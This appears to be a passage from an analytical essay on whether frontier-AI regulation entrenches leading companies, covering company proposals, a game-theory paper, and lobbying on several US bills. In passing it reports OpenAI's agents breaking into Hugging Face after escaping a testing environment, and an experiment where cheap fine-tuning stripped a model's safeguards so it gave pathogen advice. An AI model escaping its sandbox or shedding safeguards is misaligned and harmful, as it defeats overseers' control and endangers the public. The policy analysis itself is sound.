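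If an audit costs F and a company expects to pay h in damages per dollar of revenue, audits are cheaper for it than damages when its revenue exceeds F/h. With an audit cost of $10 million and expected damages of a tenth of a cent per dollar, that threshold is $10 billion. A company with $50 billion in revenue would pay $10 million for audits or $50 million in damages, while one with $100 million in revenue would pay the same $10 million for audits but only $100,000 in damages.

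Leading companies gain by backing audits over liability when the law offers a choice between the two, every developer has to buy the same audit, and damages rise in step with revenue. Any of these conditions can fail. Passing an audit doesn't remove ordinary liability, so unless the new law shields audited companies from it, a company that backs audits will pay for both. An audit requirement that applies only above $500 million in revenue costs a small start-up nothing. Damages can also be out of proportion to revenue. A single disaster could bankrupt a small developer, while a large one might survive it and could buy better insurance beforehand. Open-weight developers are in the worst position, because strangers can run their models millions of times without paying them, and a rule that held them responsible for misuse would leave them with the liability and no matching revenue.

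Defenders of start-ups object to liability too, rather than proposing it as a substitute for audits. McCune criticises SB 1047 both for its audits, which he calls "virtually impossible-to-achieve", and for its "expansive liability". Ng complains of lobbying for "unreasonable types of liability" on developers whose models other people misuse. The leading companies also disagree about audits. In July 2026, according to Axios, Anthropic endorsed a version of a Massachusetts bill with independent testing every six months, and OpenAI endorsed a version without it. If audits simply favoured large companies, both should have wanted them. Audits can also delay a release or expose an embarrassing result, which may matter more to a leading company than the auditor's fee.

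Erickson disclosed at the end of his column that he had asked Anthropic's Claude to connect the material, and that it had generated both the conclusion that this looked like a campaign for regulatory capture and nearly all of the column's text. Claude's conclusion adds little to the evidence, since a chatbot can assemble a persuasive case from whatever material its user wants connected. The argument about fixed costs has to be judged on its own merits.

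### What the accusers stand to gain

Many of the people who say frontier rules entrench the leading companies would profit if there were no such rules. Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies, and at the time of his 2023 interview he sat on the board of Meta, which was releasing its Llama models openly. LeCun worked for Meta when he made his early accusations. He has since founded an AI company and helped start Project Tapestry, an effort to train a shared open model, with Nvidia and Intel among the participants. Nvidia sells chips to companies that train and run models, open or closed. Ng's newsletter comes from DeepLearning.AI, which offers courses on running open models. Gizmodo made the charge of regulatory capture against Sacks himself, who had earned much of his fortune investing in technology companies before he advised the government on them.

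Andreessen wrote that anyone who receives a salary or grants to "foster AI panic" is probably a bootlegger, his term for someone who supports regulation because they profit from it. Alan Jacobs, who published an annotated copy of Andreessen's essay, pointed out that Andreessen never examines his own motives, even though he earns more the more AI succeeds. Applied consistently, Andreessen's test would cast doubt on a venture investor's reassurances about AI as well as a university researcher's warnings.

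An interest like this should count against a speaker when listeners have to take the speaker's word. Andreessen asks readers to believe that unnamed executives want a cartel, and his firm would not name them. Readers who know who pays McCune have good reason to check his claims against the bill. He says that SB 1047 proposed "banning open source", and that some versions would have hit individual coders and hobbyists. The cost threshold in the amended bill would have spared them, and the claim of a ban depends on the argument that nobody can take reasonable care over weights that strangers hold.

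Other parts of the case can be checked without trusting the person making it. Anyone can work out how a fixed cost affects a small company, or read whether a threshold refers to computing operations or revenue, and the answer doesn't depend on whether the person who raised the point invests in start-ups. The same reasoning applies to Anthropic, whose possible gain from mandatory audits doesn't show that audits are a bad idea. Nor does opposing regulation show independence from industry, since companies can also capture policy by weakening the rules.

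The two sides also don't divide cleanly into leaders and challengers. Microsoft, Meta and Google signed the July 2026 letter supporting open-weight models. OpenAI signed a few days after the letter appeared, although Axios had just reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers about the risks of powerful open-weight models. Anthropic did not sign and, as Willison (2026) notes, published its own position instead.

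In 2026 the White House issued an executive order on frontier models, largely because of the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to find security flaws. The order asked companies to share models with the government voluntarily. Ng wrote in The Batch that the cybersecurity risk was legitimate this time and that the order was a reasonable compromise. These statements deserve more credit because his interests would not lead one to expect them. He remained suspicious of the lobbying, however, and warned that real risks make it harder to resist excessive rules, citing the many American states that require hundreds of hours of training for a licence to braid hair.

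## The case for regulating frontier models first

Supporters of frontier rules argue that some harms from AI would be too severe, and too hard to reverse, for the law to wait until they happen. If a hiring tool is biased, the employer can stop using it and a court can compensate the people it rejected, but those remedies would do little against an epidemic. Supporters therefore want lawmakers to start with the few companies whose models could contribute to a catastrophe, whatever else lawmakers go on to regulate. The companies make this case themselves, as do academics and campaigners who want those companies to have less power.

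### Arguments from outside the companies

Arbel, Tokson and Lin (2024), three American law professors, open *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* with an experiment run by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Participants asked a Meta language model how to obtain live 1918 influenza virus so they could release it, and the model refused. The researchers then spent about $200 on further training that removed its safeguards, and the altered model gave step-by-step advice. Arbel and colleagues concede that the recipe isn't the hardest part of making a biological weapon, but they are troubled by how cheaply someone could undo a leading developer's precautions. A law on chatbots or hiring tools wouldn't have covered the altered model, because nobody was selling it.

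They also point out that models acquire abilities their designers never trained them for. ChatGPT, for example, learned from text and turned out to play chess well. A regulator who examines only a model's advertised uses can miss its other abilities, so they want oversight to begin during research and development, "over and beyond the regulation of specific applications". Their list of harms begins with discrimination, fraud and loss of privacy, and they don't accept that lawmakers must choose between addressing these harms and preventing catastrophe.

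Ball and Ramakrishnan think that, because nobody knows how dangerous frontier models will become or when, the main job of a frontier law, at least for now, is to let the public and the government find out. They also dispute that rules on uses are the lighter option, because such rules can burden developers indirectly by making customers reluctant to adopt AI at all. But they don't want frontier rules to be the only kind. They leave aside systems built for a single task, such as facial recognition or processing insurance claims, and accept that harmful uses of AI may need new laws.

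The best-known independent advocate is Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and pioneer of modern AI. In *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* (2024), he defended SB 1047, arguing that nobody lets drug or aircraft companies "grade their own homework". He noted that the bill's requirements were close to what many leading companies had already promised voluntarily, and he wanted a legal duty so that they would compete on equal terms. He also rejected the complaint that the bill would ban open models, because developers had to be able to shut down only the copies they still controlled. The office of Scott Wiener, the state senator who introduced the bill, helped arrange the article, so it was part of a campaign, but that doesn't change what the bill required.

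Voluntary promises have a poor record. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US policy group, wrote in 2026 that each of the three leading developers had walked back or worked around its own safety commitments in the previous two years, and that no existing law required a developer's precautions to be adequate. The group's August framework suggests that the government was nevertheless exerting control without a statute. According to ARI, the Trump administration was by then regularly preventing the release of frontier models on criteria it had not specified. Even a company that dislikes regulation might prefer written rules to unspecified criteria.

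In spring 2026, these advocates gained an argument against Anthropic in particular. Anthropic judged its Mythos model too dangerous for general release because it could find unknown flaws in important software, and shared it with a small group of firms so that they could repair their systems. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Mythos cybersecurity capabilities require urgent international cooperation* that the first recipients were all American technology companies, and that the Bank of England had to press for access on behalf of British banks. Bengio told her it made no sense for "private individuals" to be "deciding the fate of infrastructure for everyone else", and called for a body like the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Michael Posner of New York University made the same comparison in *It's Time to Regulate Frontier AI the Way We Regulate Drugs*. An article in Just Security,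 a law and policy journal, argued that a government that refuses to regulate the strongest laboratories still needs them and so "remains at their mercy".

Anthropic may have chosen the recipients well, but Bengio's objection would still apply because it concerns who gets to choose. The objection also counts against the charge that regulation entrenches the leading companies, because here the leading company gains power from the lack of a law.

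Bengio has a stake in regulation, though a much smaller one than a frontier developer has. The Logic, a Canadian business publication, reports that he wants independent auditors or insurers to assess developers' products because regulators lack the expertise. LawZero, the non-profit he founded, is developing an AI tool that could act as a guardrail for other systems, and compulsory checks might increase demand for it.

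### Why Anthropic moved from transparency to a power to block

Before 2026, Anthropic mainly asked lawmakers for transparency rules that would require developers to publish their safety procedures and tests and report serious incidents. Dario Amodei explained the reasons for this approach, and why he had come to want more, in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

In 2023 and 2024, he writes, Anthropic expected that AI might eventually help people make biological weapons or behave dangerously on its own, but couldn't say what form these risks would take or how best to test for them. Detailed laws might have produced pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. He bases this on Anthropic's experience with its voluntary safety policy. When the company fixes a rigid list of requirements for future models, he says, unimportant items will likely take up 95 percent of the effort,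 and some of the largest risks will be missing from the list. A statute is much harder to change than a company's own policy.

Amodei also gives a political reason, which is that most policymakers saw AI as something like the latest consumer app, and modest measures "felt like all that was possible". The two reasons are somewhat inconsistent. If Anthropic thought transparency was the right policy, it had no reason to ask for anything stricter. If it was settling for what legislators would accept, SB 1047 is hard to explain, because California's legislature passed that stricter bill while Anthropic was giving it only qualified support. The worry about badly aimed rules therefore has to explain most of Anthropic's caution, and Amodei says it explains his mixed feelings about SB 1047.

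Transparency was meant to supply evidence for better-aimed laws later. Amodei thinks Mythos has now supplied it. Anthropic says the model found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. He concludes that the risks "are clearly here" and asks for compulsory testing by qualified outsiders of every model above a threshold of computing power. They would test for four risks:

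- cyberattacks
- biological weapons
- loss of human control over AI systems
- automated AI research that could speed up the other three

If the outside assessment showed an unacceptable risk in one of these areas, the government could block or reverse the release. Amodei wants the law to limit this power to these four risks and to guard against political favouritism.

Amodei compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which modern economies need but which can kill many people if badly designed or operated. His main regulatory model is the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which requires aircraft to pass technical tests before they carry passengers and can ground them later. He adds that the most powerful systems may one day be more like nuclear material than aircraft, and would then need stricter control, but he doesn't want to write those rules yet.

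The aviation comparison depends on inspectors knowing what to test for, and Anthropic acknowledges that they do not yet. The detailed framework it published with the essay (Anthropic, 2026) describes the evaluation of frontier AI as a young discipline without a mature system of independent evaluators. Amodei's reason for holding back in 2024 has therefore weakened but not disappeared. It has weakened most for cyberattacks, where he can point to what a model has done. For biology he says only that risks "may soon follow", and for autonomous AI that they "may not be far behind". By his own test, that the law should wait until a risk has a definite shape, his case is strong for cyberattacks and more speculative for his other three categories. A month after he wrote, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which made the case on loss of control more concrete.

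The framework is also more tentative than the essay. Anthropic offers several "possible approaches" to blocking models and says that policymakers could begin with a lighter version. Under one option, an agency could act only by going to court, and only on listed failures, such as an unqualified evaluator or an evaluator's finding of significant risk. The duties would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Axios, in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, judged that the proposals went far beyond anything then under serious consideration in Washington and predicted that people would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. However, a power to block dangerous models would first affect the company with the most capable model, and in the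 spring of 2026 Anthropic had a strong claim to being that company.

### What Amodei says about "downstream applications"

Critics who suspect Anthropic of wanting strict rules for future models and loose ones for present products can cite Amodei's essay. He writes that for "downstream applications of AI", as opposed to AI itself, he is "more worried about the regulatory apparatus slowing down progress" than about it failing to deal with important risks.

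In context, the passage is about other technologies that AI may speed up. Amodei names biomedicine, energy and materials science, but discusses only drug approval in detail. He expects AI to produce many more candidate drugs than regulators can handle, with larger benefits and fewer side effects. The FDA and its European counterpart typically take seven or eight years to consider a drug, partly because they assume that most candidates will fail. Amodei wants them to prepare standards now for accepting AI simulations in place of some animal tests, and for using computer-generated comparison groups so that trials can recruit fewer patients. He says he doesn't want this to lead to "snake-oil drugs".

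The passage doesn't mention chatbots, hiring software or generated images. Elsewhere in the essay, Amodei asks for several new restrictions on the use of AI, mostly by governments. He would ban fully autonomous weapons in domestic law enforcement and stop agencies from buying bulk personal data that they could analyse with AI. Anthropic's summary page, also called *Policy on the AI Exponential*, says a federal frontier law should leave states free to regulate child safety and consumer protection.

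The critic still has some grounds for the objection. "Downstream applications" is a broad phrase that a lobbyist could apply to a lending algorithm as easily as to a cancer drug. The essay also goes into some detail on frontier testing but proposes no particular rule for commercial products already on sale. Amodei gives such rules little attention, but the quotation doesn't show that he opposes them. A harder question for him is why he uses drug approval both as a model for regulating AI and as his example of excessive caution. He gives no limit on how long a frontier test could take.

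### OpenAI on private power

OpenAI disputes the charge that frontier rules would entrench the leading companies. In September 2026 Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" on frontier risks. He argued that a serious public framework "should reduce, not increase, the concentration of power" because it would replace that private system with standards accountable to voters and subject to independent checks. He would apply the requirements only to the "handful of well-resourced laboratories" with the most capable systems, and exempt start-ups, small developers and researchers far from the frontier. He also warned against using safety law to restrict open-weight models, most of which, he said, compete on cost and control rather than at the frontier.

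Lehane means the power to decide what risks the public runs, while Andreessen and others who fear a cartel mean market power. A law could take the first kind of power away from OpenAI without reducing its market share, and could even increase that share if customers trusted approved models more. Limiting the law to a few rich companies better addresses the fear of a cartel, but it doesn't settle the matter. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, notes in *How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults* (2026) that start-ups dispute whether exemptions based on revenue spare them.

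OpenAI said in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), its June blueprint for a federal law, that no single laboratory should decide the pace of AI. It proposed that the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation test the most capable models before release. The public would learn more under this plan, but the company would still make the final decision, because the centre could only recommend changes and the company could release the model anyway if the centre missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, contrasts this with Anthropic's FAA-style plan, published eight days later, in which the government could block a release.

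By September Lehane went further and wanted governments to set common standards for when development should slow or stop. The same article endorsed a California bill on companion chatbots, so at least by then OpenAI wasn't offering frontier rules as a complete substitute for product rules.

### How a weak product rule can reduce safety

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how regulating the makers of AI products could make AI less safe, even if harm reaches people through those products. The paper uses game theory, the mathematics of how people act when each one's best choice depends on the others'. In its game, one player, the creator, builds a general-purpose model, and the other, the adapter, turns it into a product for a particular field, such as medicine.

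The regulator first sets a minimum level of safety for the creator, the adapter, or both. The two companies then agree how to split the revenue. Next, the creator decides how safe to make the model, and the adapter decides how much safety to add. If either company walks away, both earn nothing.

In the simplest version, revenue equals the safety level of the finished product, and the creator and adapter split it equally. If the creator brings safety to x and the adapter raises it to y, the creator pays x² and the adapter pays (y − x)². With no rule, the adapter always adds 0.25, because beyond that, extra safety costs it more than it earns. The creator also contributes 0.25, so the finished product has a safety level of 0.50.

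Suppose the regulator requires only the adapter to deliver at least 0.49. The creator can then contribute nothing. Without the rule, that would have left the product at 0.25 and halved the creator's revenue, but now the adapter has to make up the difference, and it does so because it still earns slightly more than it spends. The creator makes more money, the adapter makes almost none, and the product is less safe than before the rule.

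| Minimum safety | Creator's contribution | Final safety | Creator's profit | Adapter's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.49 for the adapter only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.0049 |
| 0.50 for the creator, 1 for the adapter | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The same formulas can give a loss larger than 0.01. With an equal split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 backfires, and one just above 0.375 reduces the product's safety by about a quarter. In Laufer and colleagues' worked example, the companies renegotiate the split after the regulator announces the rule. The creator then contributes 0.245 but takes about 88 percent of the revenue, and the product again ends at 0.49. Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever both companies share the revenue, some weak minimum for the adapter alone will backfire. A minimum at or above the level the companies would have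 reached without regulation cannot backfire.

The last row of the table suggests a reason for companies to ask for regulation that is unrelated to keeping out rivals. The creator and the adapter would each gain if both invested more, but the adapter would be tempted to cut back once the creator had invested. A rule that binds both makes the adapter's promise to invest credible. This motive doesn't obviously fit Stigler's account of why industries seek regulation, and it doesn't require a "bootlegger" seeking protection from competitors.

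The result depends on strong assumptions. There is one creator, so the adapter can't switch to a developer that makes safer models. Costs rise with the square of the effort, compliance is perfect, and buyers pay more for safer products. That last assumption fits a medical tool better than pandemic risks, since a chatbot's customers don't pay extra to protect strangers. Laufer and colleagues also treat safety as a single number, so an adapter's effort can replace a creator's. But a hiring company's audit for racial bias doesn't stop a model from explaining how to make a virus, and it would give the creator no reason to relax its biological safeguards. Backfiring also occurred in simulations that added performance as a second quality, but both companies still worked on the same kind of safety.

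The paper warns against weak rules that apply only to companies that adapt frontier models. It doesn't support regulating only frontier developers either, because rules on both work best in its model. It has no data on how real companies respond to regulation.

### Accusations of capture as a lobbying tactic

Some defenders of frontier rules argue that opponents use the charge of regulatory capture to defeat regulation. *Reverse Regulatory Capture*, a short post on an online forum, uses its title as the name for this tactic. It works best on people who distrust large companies. They would normally favour regulating those companies, but an investor who wants no rules can turn them against a rule by convincing them that the companies wrote it.

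The post recommends being as suspicious of companies that oppose regulation as of those that ask for it. It also suggests checking what people said before they had money at stake, and whether their views changed when their interests did. Bengio, who built his reputation in universities, is easier to judge this way than Amodei, who has held senior posts at AI companies for more than a decade. The reply to a reader who asked for an example of reverse capture did not include one.

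Andreessen and LeCun are plausible candidates for reverse capture because each had a financial interest when they made their accusations. Someone who alleges reverse capture should also show that the accusation influenced policy, as Carpenter and Moss require for ordinary capture. Even proof of reverse capture would not refute the argument about fixed costs.

### What this leaves open about products

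Few of these advocates claim that frontier rules make product rules unnecessary. Frazier comes closest, as he would leave the vast majority of "Boring AI" applications free of new restrictions. He uses that term for everything other than "Powerful AI", Amodei's term for systems smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields. As an example of a poor rule, Frazier cites a proposal in Utah and Washington to make companion chatbots remind users, sometimes every hour, that they are talking to AI. He argues that nobody knows whether the reminders work and that they may teach people to ignore warnings that matter.

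That is a reason to test reminders before requiring them everywhere, or to give the law an expiry date, as Frazier suggests. It doesn't show that companion chatbots need no rules. Amodei made much the same complaint about early frontier laws, and concluded that legislators should gather evidence and then regulate.

A model could pass all four of Amodei's tests and still help a landlord turn away tenants because of their race, or encourage a lonely teenager to stop eating. Neither harm is a cyberattack, a weapon or a loss of control, so an evaluator working under his proposal would have no reason to look for it. OpenAI's 2025 claim that almost all current uses of AI should carry minimal additional regulation therefore needs a separate argument, either that existing law already deals with such harms or that the burden of new product rules would outweigh the harms they prevent.

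## How companies have lobbied on frontier-model laws

People explain the companies' support for frontier rules in four ways, and each predicts something different once a legislature is considering a bill.

- If the companies want to deflect attention from their products, they should support frontier bills and resist bills on chatbots, hiring tools and other uses.
- If they want to entrench themselves, they should support strict and costly frontier bills, because a cheap rule keeps no rival out.
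- If they mainly want to avoid costs, they should oppose anything that requires more than they already do.
- If they sincerely fear a catastrophe, they should support rules that bind themselves, including some they would find inconvenient.

A company that backs a law requiring it to publish a safety plan it already publishes could be acting on almost any of these motives. A company's support is more informative when the bill would burden it. The amendments a company requests are also informative, because they show which provisions it objected to. Five American bills since 2024 provide both kinds of evidence.

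### SB 1047

California's SB 1047 was the first detailed frontier bill that the American companies had to take a position on. It would have required developers to file safety plans, take reasonable care, hire outside auditors, and be able to shut their models down completely. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to verify their customers' identities. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier rules published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, judges that the bill went much further than the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Experts told the center that even staunch European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome at the time.

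OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed Scott Wiener's California bill. Meta warned that it would make the state unfavourable to AI development, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint. In a letter to Wiener, OpenAI (2024) argued that federal agencies should handle biological and nuclear risks, and that states would compete with those agencies for scarce experts. It instead supported federal backing for the government's AI Safety Institute, wider access to research computing, and AI education. As OpenAI described them, none of these measures would have required developers to do anything, so the letter fits well with the view that companies lobby to avoid costs.

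OpenAI's letter to Wiener fits poorly with the theory that AI companies are trying to steer lawmakers away from present products. In it, OpenAI said that states could write "targeted AI policies" on bias in hiring and on deepfakes, and offered to work on them. A company trying to deflect attention would hardly suggest those topics, although the offer commits OpenAI to nothing until someone drafts a bill.

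More than 150 organisations and individuals opposed SB 1047, outnumbering its supporters by more than three to one, according to Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California*. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against it. Landon Klein of the Future of Life Institute, which backed the bill, said venture investors had mobilised a network of AI companies, which made the opposition look larger than it was among the public. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) objected that the bill "regulates model development instead of misuse". R Street Institute's *Elon Musk, OpenAI, Anthropic differ on California’s AI safety bill* lists the signatories, who included R Street itself and the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose partners include Google. R Street casts the leading developers as the "bootleggers" of AI regulation,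 meaning companies that support rules for their own gain, and it was on the same side as three of those developers in opposing this bill.

Anthropic first told legislators that it would support the bill if they amended it. Legislators made some of the changes it wanted, dropping a proposed Frontier Model Division that would have issued prescriptive guidance and greatly narrowing the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. Anthropic (2024) then told Governor Gavin Newsom in a letter that the bill was "halfway between our suggested version and the original" and that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs". It thought the burden was feasible "for companies like ours" and expected smaller developers to be largely exempt. It still objected to the remaining powers to seek injunctions before harm, the customer checks, the short deadlines for reporting incidents, and whistleblower protections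 that it considered open to abuse.

This is the best-documented case of a company weakening a frontier bill, and Anthropic did it openly. It meets two parts of Carpenter and Moss's standard for proving capture, since the company meant to change the bill and probably did. It is harder to say whether the change went against the public interest, because that depends on whether a new regulator writing detailed rules in 2024 would have aimed them at the right risks, which Anthropic doubted. Yet Anthropic also counted the bill's clarification that developers may share responsibility for foreseeable misuse of their models as a benefit, which Erickson's theory that large companies favour audits to escape liability doesn't predict.

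Many opponents had called SB 1047 an attempt at regulatory capture by the big AI companies. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, by a blogger who had supported the bill, says the opposition of OpenAI, Meta and Google proved these critics "exactly wrong". Their opposition does refute the claim that the leading companies as a group wanted the bill, but not the argument about fixed costs, because a law can protect companies that lobbied against it.

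Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it held large systems to strict standards even when they performed only basic functions. He also said that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

### SB 53

Wiener's second attempt was much milder. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days (24 hours if lives are in imminent danger), and protect whistleblowers. Wiener's office said in a California State Senate release that the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments", meaning promises that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made. In July 2025 legislators added a requirement to hire an outside evaluator, then removed it before the final vote. Under the law as passed, a developer need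 only disclose whether it used one.

Anthropic endorsed California's bill in September 2025. It would have preferred a federal law, but said that AI advances "won't wait for consensus in Washington", as The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* reports. The endorsement is weak evidence of its motives, since the company already did most of what the bill required. Albergotti (2025), in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill*, reported that Anthropic was urging members of Congress that spring to vote against a federal ban on state AI laws, and that this had angered White House officials while most technology chief executives were courting them. This lobbying is better evidence of its motives, because a company that cared only about costs would have welcomed the ban.

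OpenAI instead asked California to treat a developer as compliant if it signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, made the request in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, an August 2025 letter to Newsom sent while the bill was pending. OpenAI had just signed the Code and was already committed to a federal agreement. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* called the proposal a "free pass" for companies that met looser guidelines elsewhere.

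That criticism is fair only to the half of the proposal that covers federal agreements. The EU code isn't obviously looser than SB 53, because it requires outside evaluations, with exceptions, and the final California law doesn't. In 2025 a federal agreement meant voluntary tests of a model's national-security risks, so under the proposal a company could have met California's requirements by signing one, without publishing a safety framework or protecting whistleblowers.

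Lehane also asked California to exempt smaller developers from duties that "larger companies are in a better position to bear". A company trying to entrench itself would be expected to want smaller developers to bear those duties too. After the legislature passed the bill, Meta called it a step in the right direction, with room for improvement.

### The RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before California finished with SB 53. The version it passed was stricter than SB 53 and required outside audits. An early version also covered "distilled" models, which developers train on the outputs of a larger model, if the computing cost at least $5 million.

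Industry groups lobbied against New York's AI bill without success, then turned to Governor Kathy Hochul. Bloomberg Law's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025) names NetChoice and the American Innovators Network. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents Google and Meta among others, also opposed the bill, and Jack Clark of Anthropic criticised it.

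Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after months of negotiation over its text, which dropped the audit requirement, the whistleblower protections and the clause on distilled models. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) attributes the removal of the audit requirement to "heavy industry influence", and CSIS mentions fierce opposition to it. The Chicago broadcaster WTTW reports that New York kept a single audit for developers when they first become large enough, but CSIS reads the signed text as requiring only disclosure. CSIS calls the loss of the whistleblower protections a missed opportunity because they are cheap and effective. Dropping the clause on distilled models mostly helped small developers, while dropping the audits helped the largest, so the changes reduced the burden across the industry and did little to favour its leaders over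 their challengers.

### SB 315

Illinois restored the audit requirement when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026. From January 2028, large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor each year to check whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the state's attorney general can pursue them. A $3 million fine is 0.6 percent of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, the threshold for California's heaviest duties.

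OpenAI and Anthropic both supported Illinois's AI safety bill before it passed. The Chamber of Progress asked legislators to vote it down. WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill* lists Google, Apple, Amazon and Andreessen Horowitz among its partners, and quotes its founder, Adam Kovacevich, objecting that the bill would expose sensitive systems to "untested auditors". TechNet, a network of technology executives, told a committee that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, according to WTTW's *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026).

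The audit that survived is limited. An auditor can report that a company broke a promise, but the law doesn't require anyone to assess whether the promise was adequate. The drafters also amended the bill at the request of several parties, including Anthropic, a safety group, the state's emergency agency and Senate Republicans. WTTW's *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* reports that the changes postponed a deadline from 2027 to 2028, added fees for large developers, and clarified that the bill creates no civil liability. It doesn't identify who requested each change.

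OpenAI and Anthropic had already disagreed over liability in Illinois. In April 2026 OpenAI backed SB 3444, under which a developer would not be liable for an AI catastrophe, even one that killed 100 people, if the developer had published a safety plan and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic called this a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and supported another bill, SB 3261. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) quotes Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has worked on liability bills, calling the OpenAI-backed approach "pretty indefensible".

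Lehane later told WIRED that OpenAI's blanket support for SB 3444 had been an oversight and that the company had never supported the shield. That is hard to reconcile with an OpenAI spokesperson's statement in April that the company supported the bill's approach because it reduced the risk of serious harm, since the shield was most of what the bill did. By June, OpenAI had written in its blueprint for a federal law that liability rules "should not provide blanket safe harbors".

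### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the US House in July 2026. The bill would place more duties on larger developers, and the largest would have to publish safety frameworks, undergo independent audits, and report serious incidents to a new under secretary in the Commerce Department. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office, quotes a co-sponsor who cited that week's news that an AI system had escaped its developer's testing environment, a reference to OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face.

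Unlike the California and New York bills, this one became stricter between draft and introduction. It was first published in June as part of a 269-page discussion draft. Over the next seven weeks, the sponsors narrowed the clause overriding state laws and strengthened the audit and reporting provisions, according to *What They're Saying*, a release from Lori Trahan's office. The release quotes praise from safety groups, policy researchers and organisations that want a market in outside verification, but quotes no AI developer. Some of those quoted would presumably gain work from the bill.

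The trade group TechNet called the June draft "a constructive starting point" but responded to the bill in July by welcoming only "the continued evolution of the conversation."

According to Diario Libre's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind apoyan auditorías externas obligatorias para la IA* (2026), which summarises a Politico report, OpenAI's Lehane told one of the bill's sponsors in September that the company could support independent verification. It was the first time OpenAI had backed a specific federal mandate for outside evaluators, but it supported only that provision, not the whole bill.

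In June, Anthropic asked Congress to require independent tests and to let states keep their powers unless Congress passed a "rigorous" law, CNA's *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* reports. By October, the company was circulating its own draft bill. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

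The FRONTIER Act had not become law by December. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the bill was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September and that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. Democrats then won both chambers, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) wrote in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it was still unclear what form the new majority's work on AI would take.

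| Bill | Outcome | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google and Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Vetoed, September 2024 | Opposed | Sought amendments, then judged that benefits "likely outweigh" costs | Both opposed |
| SB 53 | Signed, September 2025 | Asked for other frameworks to count as compliance | Supported | Meta called it a step in the right direction after it passed |
| RAISE Act | Signed, December 2025 | Said in 2026 that it had supported the law | Jack Clark criticised the bill | A trade group representing both opposed the bill |
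| SB 315 | Signed, July 2026 | Supported | Supported | A trade group with Google as a partner opposed the bill |
| FRONTIER Act | Not passed by December 2026 | Supported its audit provision | Asked for independent testing; circulated its own draft | Google DeepMind backed compulsory outside audits |

### What OpenAI "has supported"

In his September 2026 article, Lehane wrote that OpenAI "has supported" SB 53, the RAISE Act, SB 315 and independent audits in a Massachusetts bill. This is accurate for Illinois's SB 315 but misleading for California's SB 53. His 2025 letter neither named SB 53 nor asked the governor to sign it, and OpenAI wanted a way to comply without following the state's own rules. OpenAI praised SB 53 and the RAISE Act as models for Congress in 2026, when both were already law and neither required audits.

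The Massachusetts claim is ambiguous. Axios reported in July that OpenAI had endorsed the version of the bill that didn't require independent testing every six months. OpenAI could have supported an audit of whether a company follows its own procedures while opposing an outside test of its model.

Lehane was franker about four other California bills that he endorsed in the same article, on subjects such as auditors' qualifications and children's use of chatbots. He admitted that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of them, and said it had changed its mind because of the recent jump in AI capabilities. New evidence is a good reason to change position, but it can't be the only one here, because OpenAI endorsed SB 315 in May, two months before its agents broke into Hugging Face.

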